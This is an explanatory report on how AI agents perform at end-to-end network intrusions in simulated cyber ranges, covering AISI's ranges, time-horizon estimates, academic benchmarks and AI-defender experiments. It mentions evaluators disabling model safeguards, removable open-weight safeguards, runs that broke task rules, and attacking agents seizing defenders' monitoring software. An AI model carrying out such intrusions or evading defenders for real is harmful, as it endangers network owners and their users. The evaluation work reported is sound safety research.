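# AI agents and end-to-end network intrusions in cyber ranges: what the tests show

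## From single security tasks to whole networks: how the ability is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line. Evaluators test whether agents can break into computer networks by having them attack a cyber range, a simulated network isolated from real ones. Much of the published evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in November 2023, which had tested more than 30 of the most capable models by the end of 2025. Its early tests were small security puzzles. In the newer ones, an agent has to take over a whole simulated network in one attempt without human help, which evaluators call end-to-end completion.

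A network intrusion usually runs through several stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns which machines and services the network contains and where they might be weak. Initial access gives the attacker a first foothold or connection inside the network. Attackers seldom land on the machine they want, so they then go from one compromised machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. The final objective might be to steal a database, halt a production line or control every machine. The order is not strict, since an attacker who reaches a new part of the network has to look around again. AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 post about an Anthropic model, that real attacks chain together dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks.

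A narrow cyber task is a self-contained puzzle that tests one skill used in a network intrusion. It is often a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, where the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. A range contains many machines and an attack path, a chain of weaknesses that the designers planted so that the range can be solved. The agent has to work out which machines matter, remember what it has learned and use the result of one step in the next. AISI's ranges largely leave out how the attacker first gets in. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, explains that their attack chains begin at the point of initial access.

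### Why a chain is harder than its links

The attack in AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^32. Raising p from 95% to 99% would therefore raise the chance of finishing from about 19% to about 72%, and even odds require 97.9% per step. This means that success rates on whole networks can rise abruptly while the underlying skills improve steadily.

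The calculation is crude, partly because agents can try again. If an agent gets one independent second attempt at every step, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chain's success rate rises from 19% to 92%. Retrying requires a larger token budget, which is the most text, counted in word fragments, that a model may process in one run. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 study of such budgets, describes how one long run gives an agent room to explore and fix its mistakes. Retrying also carried little risk in the ranges that AISI had built by spring 2026, because agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

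Steps also differ in difficulty. If 31 steps are certain and the last succeeds three times in ten, the whole chain succeeds 30% of the time. The average step succeeds 97.8% of the time, so the formula for equal steps would give 49%. Something like this happened to GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. On The Last Ones it kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the record of progress whether such a stall comes from a missing security skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan. The distinction affects the calculation because a second attempt helps an agent that was unlucky but does little for one that lacks the skill.

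### What AISI had found by the end of 2025

AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in chat. As models caught up with each kind of test, it moved to CTF tasks, where the model has to act, and then to ranges. Its narrow tasks fall into four levels, defined by the experience a human would need: technical non-expert, apprentice (one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten) and expert (ten or more). By July 2026 the suite held 96 tasks. AISI uses a subset of 70 for comparisons over time. This subset contains 25 apprentice tasks but only eight expert ones, so the expert-level percentages come from a small sample.

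AISI published its first overview of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The best models then completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. (Elsewhere the report starts the comparison in late 2023, at under 9%.) In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. By mid-2025, models working unaided could finish cyber tasks that would take a human expert over an hour, up from under ten minutes in early 2023. AISI put the doubling time for task length at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster.

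These scores depend partly on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model and raised the model's success rate on a development set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model needed only about 13% of the tokens to match its performance with an unoptimised one. Scores from a plain scaffold are therefore better read as a lower bound on what a model can do.

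The December 2025 results include little data on whole networks. AISI gave figures for only the first three of nine flags in one range. Each flag required a sequence of actions. Models increasingly captured the easiest flag, but success on the second and third remained low. AISI concluded that models still struggled with realistic challenges that require success at several stages. However, it scored each flag in isolation, so the figures do not cover any end-to-end attempt or show how far an agent would have got on its own.

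### How a time horizon is estimated

The eight-month figure describes the growth of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), introduced the method for software work.

An evaluator first attaches a human time to every task. As METR explains on the page where it keeps its current estimates, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The evaluator then runs the model on each task several times under a fixed budget, records how often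 it succeeds, and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are fitted parameters that set the curve's position and steepness. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, where log₂ t = a/b. The 80% horizon is always shorter, at log₂ t = (a − 1.39)/b. If b is about the same across models, the ratio between the two horizons is roughly constant and both double at roughly the same rate.

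The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. The 16 minutes measure the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the agent spends on them, which is often much shorter.

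A 50% horizon describes average success, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Because failures are concentrated in certain tasks, repeated attempts solve fewer of the failed tasks than they would if each attempt were independent.

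### From eight months to 4.7

In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate, finding that the 80% horizon on narrow cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through problems step by step) appeared. At that rate the horizon grows about 5.9-fold a year, compared with about 2.8-fold if it doubled every eight months.

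The choice of period probably explains some of the change in the doubling time. The older figure covers models from early 2023 onward, and the newer one starts with the reasoning models. METR's estimates also shorten when the starting point moves later. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its task suite, the doubling time was about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The Trends Report used a 50% success rate and the revision used 80%, but this does not explain the change, because AISI had found a doubling time of eight months at both rates in November 2025.

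The firm Lyptus Research made a separate cyber estimate by applying METR's method with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period starts | Doubling time | Growth per year |
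|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Narrow cyber | 50% and 80% | Early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Narrow cyber | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Offensive cyber | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR data, calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
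| METR | Software | 50% | 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

The estimates agree that the doubling time is a matter of months, but on little else. The 17-fold figure comes from a short period, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is based on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this error through METR's whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a reason to trust the trend more than any claim that a given model can handle tasks of a certain length.

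Even an accurately measured time horizon can grow without a matching gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the same is true of cyber tasks, some of the early growth in AISI's figures required little improvement in ability.

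The token budget matters more than any of this. AISI found that agents need more compute for tasks that take humans longer, and that an hour-long task uses millions of tokens. A cap of 2.5 million therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For frontier models in mid-2026, raising the cap to 50 million increased the estimated 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. For models from the preceding year, it made the fitted trend about 60% steeper. AISI kept the low cap so that models from different years could be compared. The 4.7-month figure therefore depends partly on the cap and probably understates the pace of progress.

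### Where the measure ran out

Estimating a model's time horizon from a logistic curve requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and by May 2026 AISI's narrow tasks no longer produced enough failures. Only six tasks were estimated at eight hours or more, the longest at 12 hours, and few people had been timed on them. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. When a model passes nearly everything, a horizon of 15 hours and one of 150 fit the data almost equally well, so the upper error bars in AISI's chart became very large. Without the cap, AISI could not calculate horizons at all. Both models were clearly above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

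METR met the same limit with a larger suite. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but humans had been timed on only five of them, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if runs that broke a task's rules counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

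Longer puzzles would have extended the scale for a while, but they would still have tested skills one by one. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, so it does not calculate horizons from them. Instead, it counts the steps an agent completes and the attempts that reach the end. By that month, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had finished at least one range, and AISI was already building harder ones and planned to add active defences.

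## The institute's cyber ranges: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's two ranges in spring 2026 simulate different kinds of target. The Last Ones represents a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without login credentials and has to find weaknesses, obtain credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database.

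Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps but went unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, so steps in the two ranges are not comparable.

AISI's step counts are useful because most runs fail, and a count of completed runs doesn't distinguish a run that stopped at step 3 from one that stopped at step 31.

### The first completions

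In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

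Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT systems that an attacker has to cross to reach the industrial controls, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack the controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed on Cooling Tower in the same way but completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts.

In May AISI published higher figures. GPT-5.5 now completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI did not explain the change, but its chart may show a different version of the model, because the chart description in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* uses the label GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Mythos result came from a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. AISI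 concluded that capability can jump without the release of a new model.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts leave a lot to luck. A model with a true success rate of 30% will finish exactly three times in ten only about 27% of the time. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small samples. At the 95% level it contains every rate for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors. If p is the observed share, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, its limits are:

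(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three completions in ten, from 31% to 83% for six in ten, and from 6% to 51% for two in ten.

The difference between two and three completions for GPT-5.5 therefore means nothing by itself. The completion counts are stronger evidence of improvement between the two Mythos checkpoints, but still weak. If both checkpoints were equally likely to finish, nine completions in twenty attempts would split three and six, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time.

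Even the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 looks modest on this measure. If the two models were equally good, all three completions would still come from the same model about one time in five. The six-step difference in average progress is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger, but AISI published only the minimum and maximum around those averages, which is not enough to calculate a confidence interval.

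These calculations assume that a model's attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. They also account only for chance variation between attempts on one network. Running the same range a hundred times would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network.

### Progress grows with the token budget

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges, forty times the cap it used for its time-horizon trend. On The Last Ones, the newest models completed many more steps after the first million tokens and were still gaining when the budget ran out. Older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early. There is less data for this comparison at high budgets, because AISI stopped its GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 runs at 10 million tokens and ran several later models past that point only five times.

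AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions and might reasonably have concluded that no current model could complete the range.

AISI and the security firm Irregular had already seen a similar effect on narrow cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that extra budget used to make little difference because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. From November 2025, new models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI helped them keep track of more of each run with a tool that condensed its history.

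Success on these tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of that number added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. One more doubling would bring the model to about 35%, but it would take another 50 million tokens, whereas the first doubling took only two million more.

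AISI cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely. The rule also describes an average over many separate tasks, and may not hold for completions of a single long attack. Still, the range results were rising at the limit of the token budget, so the April and May figures are best read as lower bounds. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so money was not the main constraint.

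### Kimi K3 and the open-weight models

By July 2026 an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, had also finished The Last Ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks, and 28.5 for the leading US models.

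One completion in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. The Wilson interval runs from 2% to 40%, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time. Still, the one completion shows that the model was capable of carrying out the attack.

The evidence that Kimi K3 trails the frontier is stronger. Four released closed-weight models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. If Kimi K3 had been as good as the model with seven, a difference this large would have come up only about 2% of the time. For the model with six, the figure is about 6%. ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known weaknesses in browser software, also showed a gap. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, full control of the target program, while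 the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

The lag can also be measured in months. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about five months earlier. In the same month, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models only four months older. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks.

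Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For the US models, the evaluators disabled the safeguards that apply in public use. This difference matters less once Kimi K3's parameters are public, because users can then remove its safeguards. TechInformed reported that Moonshot released the parameters after the evaluation.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network designed to be solvable. After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges.

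Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for the most privileged administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. AISI told the agent to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave it no further guidance.

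AISI planted no attack path in Zero Energy. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use a path by themselves in a network that has been through threat modelling and a security design review. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy was not certain to have a solution, so a failed run could have meant that the agent was too weak or that the network had no usable weakness.

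In the first tests, GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts on the range and succeeded every time. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in each of its 11 completed attempts, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

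When every run succeeds, the lower limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 12 of 12 this is 12/15.84, so the interval runs from about 76% to 100%. For 11 of 11 the lower limit is 74%, and counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce it to 65%. The results therefore support the claim that both Astra models solve this network reliably under these conditions, but not that either is more reliable than the other.

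The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer than any difference between models on The Last Ones. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, the upper limit on its success rate would be 56%, well below Astra's lower limit. However, AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Time and cost do separate the two Astra models:

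| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| 95% Wilson interval | 76–100% | 74–100% |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 40% as much. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on the far easier Last Ones. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building it, so it doesn't show how AI attackers compare with human ones.

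### What AISI means by original research

AISI described both Astra models' work as original and experimental security research. An agent on a range with a planted path can get far by recognising a familiar kind of weakness and applying a known method. On Zero Energy, the agents instead formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, tested them with experiments, and combined what they learned from different systems. When existing tools did not work, they repaired them or built new ones. Zorz adds that the work drew on network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography.

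AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The range itself may partly explain the behaviour, since it offered no easy route and an agent has little reason to do research when a known method will work. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the range cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike the completion figures, AISI's description of how the agents worked is a qualitative judgement with no counts to support it.

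### The conditions behind the results

The three ranges differ in several respects at once:

| Condition | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Company network, about 20 machines | Industrial control system, reached through IT systems | Small company network without cloud systems or real users |
| Attack path | Planted, 32 steps | Planted, seven steps | None planted |
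| Starting access | Initial access already gained | Initial access already gained | No credentials, but a setup error opened internal systems |
| Defensive tools | None | None | Automated security controls |
| Active defenders | None | None | None |
| Consequence of alerts | No penalty | No penalty | No human or AI response |

AISI tested all three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the publicly available products. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

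The setup error matters most for interpreting the result. AISI intended the agents to break in through the machines that face the outside world, but a misconfiguration let them reach protected internal systems directly. AISI says that they in effect started with an attacker's foothold. Zero Energy therefore leaves initial access largely untested, as The Last Ones does. The statement that the network had no planted path also needs qualifying, because the designers accidentally left an opening. Real networks contain accidental openings too, but the test cannot show whether the agents would have got in without this one.

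Other conditions also made the task easier. AISI turned off a set of built-in Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onward. To succeed, an agent only had to gain administrative control. It did not have to stay hidden, keep its access or cause damage.

The network's small size could have hindered the agents by giving them fewer ways in, or helped them by leaving less to search. The network had none of the outdated systems that accumulate in real companies, and it had no cloud services, which AISI acknowledged is unusual today. However, the agents had no internet access and no human to steer them. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that either a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve them.

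AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much. The results do not show which of the added difficulties mattered, and AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on the range. The next version of Zero Energy will have two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, so AISI can measure initial access separately from lateral movement.

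## Experiments by universities, laboratories and other evaluators

AISI's findings come from tests on a few networks that one institute built. Other groups have run their own experiments with different models, time limits and scoring. They also find that agents are improving quickly, but many of the scores they report are far lower than AISI's. They have also tested things that AISI has not, such as live networks and AI defenders.

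### Incalmo and the models that outgrew it

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, including a copy of the network in the 2017 Equifax data breach. It was one of the first tests on networks of that size. According to Anthropic, no model completed an attack unaided, and the best result was a single file stolen by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The researchers then added Incalmo, a toolkit that turns high-level actions chosen by the model, such as moving to another machine, into commands. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more.

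A later version of the work, *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 40 networks and counted a success whenever an agent obtained at least one critical asset. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with the Incalmo toolkit and on three with the best alternative scaffold. Smaller models also succeeded on most networks with the toolkit, so it mattered more than model size. Without the toolkit, models pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong and lost track as the record of the run grew.

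The toolkit's designers built some of its functions with the test scenarios in mind, so these figures partly reflect the designers' work. All the attacks used publicly known weaknesses, and nobody defended the networks.

Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a command line and standard security tools. It succeeded on the Equifax range in two of five trials (95% Wilson interval: 12% to 77%). The success was partial. In the example Anthropic describes, Sonnet 4.5 took at least two database files, whereas Sonnet 3.5 had taken all 48 with Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of nine ranges without Incalmo.

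In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 without Incalmo on eight networks from the same benchmark. Given an hour for each network, it captured every flag on the four small and medium ones and 67 of 164 flags overall. These studies used different networks and scaffolds, so their results can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but newer models clearly needed less of Incalmo's help.

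A specialised scaffold can hinder an agent. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attack scaffolds with two general coding agents on a set of security challenges. The coding agents, given only simple prompts, scored 72 and 69, more than most of the specialised systems. Three of the six scaffolds with an external knowledge base did better when the researchers removed it, because badly matched entries had misdirected the agents. These challenges were much smaller than a company network, where help with planning and memory may be more useful.

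### Two large benchmarks

By mid-2026 researchers were testing agents on many networks in a single study. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used eight ranges modelled on company networks, with 156 machines, only 43 of them on an attack path. The agent received the address of an entry machine and had to take over as much of the network as it could within 500 steps and two hours. A separate set of tasks tested break-ins through websites, using 110 weaknesses in 15 web applications.

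GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best of six systems. Over three attempts, it completed an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. It completed 28.2% and 43.9%, respectively, at least once. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness. After taking over a machine, they often failed to search it for information that would have opened the next one.

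In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the building of ranges. Their system links publicly known weaknesses into three-stage attacks and keeps a network only if an AI agent with detailed instructions can complete the attack. Their benchmark, RangeBench, contains 1,148 networks, with each of 287 attacks set in networks of four sizes, from about seven to 50 machines. Four models each had one attempt at every network under each condition, with limits of 300 turns and one hour.

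Kimi K3 did best, but its score depended heavily on what it knew at the start:

| Information given to Kimi K3 | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| Entry address and objective | 15.4% |
| The above and a map of the network | 20.1% |
| All of the above, plus the services to attack, their known weaknesses and the necessary credentials | 55.7% |

The map helped little, but naming the targets and their weaknesses more than doubled the score. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect, with detailed hints raising GPT-5.5's score inside their networks from 31.7% to 46.3%. Working out what to attack was therefore a large part of the difficulty in both benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues note that naming a public weakness may also help a model recall what it learned about that weakness in training.

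Their main finding is a gap between early and sustained compromise. Even with full information, 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that took the first machine failed to finish, depending on the model. The gap arises because those runs still had two more stages to complete and could fail at either. Kimi K3 reached the first objective in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. It therefore completed each later stage in about 87% of the runs that reached it, a higher rate than on the first. The other three models also had higher success rates per stage after the first machine. These figures don't show whether the later stages were harder or easier, because the runs that failed early never reached them.

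*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can install a lasting foothold, which Zero Energy did not require. In 65 multi-machine tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each carried out an installation on at least one target in 67.7% of tasks, but their overall results differed considerably. Which agent did better depended on how the machines were connected, so a score on one network does not reliably predict a score on another.

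### Why these scores are lower than AISI's

The best system in AgentCyberRange completed less than a third of the tasks inside the networks in June 2026. In December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy every time. Much of the difference comes from the models, since neither benchmark included one as strong as Astra. Comparing GPT-5.5 with itself gives a much smaller contrast:

| Test | Model | Limit or length of run | What counts | Result |
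|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange, inside the networks | GPT-5.5 | At most 500 steps and two hours | Each task completed | 31.7% |
| RangeBench, without hints | Kimi K3 | At most 300 turns and one hour | All three stages | 15.4% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | At most 100 million tokens | All 32 steps | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Median of 15.4 hours | Control of the research section | 12 of 12 |

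Scores depend on the time limit almost as much as on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have reduced its score from perfect to zero. RangeBench's one-hour limit also affected results, since GLM-5.2's median run on the largest networks lasted the full hour.

Averages over many networks also hide large differences. In some AgentCyberRange networks, the best agents took over nearly everything, and in others they never got past the entry machine. An evaluator who tested only one of those networks could have reported almost any score. AISI's published completions come from only three networks.

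The tests also differ in how they handled safeguards and refusals. AISI disabled safeguards for the US models, while Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which can lower a score for reasons unrelated to skill.

### What AI defenders changed

Most range studies, including *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), have no active defenders, so they cannot measure how agents cope with them. Some of AgentCyberRange's networks included antivirus software, decoy services that reveal intruders, and a simulated human defender. Agents adapted when antivirus software blocked them, but they repeatedly triggered the decoys and generated warnings in the logs.

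Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, many of whom work at the security firm Alias Robotics, ran the same networks with and without AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker and had one hour. The table gives the flags it captured on two networks from Incalmo's benchmark:

| Defence | Six machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One AI defender on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
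| An AI defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One AI defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine achieved little, because the attacker could use others with the same weakness. Defending every machine stopped the attack completely, but on the larger network the defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company that did the same would also shut out its staff and customers. The researchers counted captured flags and did not score whether the network remained usable.

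They also used two more demanding ranges from a commercial supplier, where the defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network. On a range with a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took none of the 16 machines, compared with all 16 when there was no defence. On a company network, it took 45% fewer machines and needed three times as long. When a smaller model from Alias Robotics, alias2-mini, defended the company network instead, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

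*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) followed this with 20 experiments on the same two commercial ranges. Opus 4.6 attacked while imitating five known hacking groups in turn, and either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini defended. The attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs, but all ten runs on the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network alone decided the outcome. The company network let an attacker move freely after the first foothold, while the military one kept its sections strictly apart. But the defender's model affected the extent of the damage. On the company network, the attacker took an average of 9.8 machines when alias2-mini was defending and 4.6 when Opus 4.6 was. Two networks are also too few to isolate the effect of layout, especially as the company network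 contained preset passwords that made it easier to attack.

The results on the military range are weak evidence of how well the defenders performed. In earlier tests, an unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours in total to take that range, compared with four for the company network. The attacks in the 20 experiments lasted about five and a half hours, so the attacker might have failed to take the military range even without a defender.

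Defenders sometimes made matters worse. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, attackers took over the defender's own monitoring software, and some defenders locked themselves out of machines they were trying to protect. In three of the 20 runs overall, the defender never noticed the attacker. In the rest, detection took between eight minutes and more than two hours.

In the hour-long tests on Incalmo's networks, a defender with control of every machine stopped Opus 4.6 completely, but on the company network no defender kept it out. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in AISI's April tests, so the defences that stopped it may not hold against the models that solved Zero Energy.

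### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a real network. A large research university allowed them to look for weaknesses in its computer science network of about 8,000 machines, each using an account with a student's permissions. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers scored the agents' first ten hours.

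The Stanford-led team built its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component checks findings before submission. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models. Scores combined the severity of each weakness with the difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

| Participant | Overall rank | Valid findings | Share of submissions valid | Cost per hour |
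|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | About $60 (typical rate) |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 9 | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 55% | $18 |

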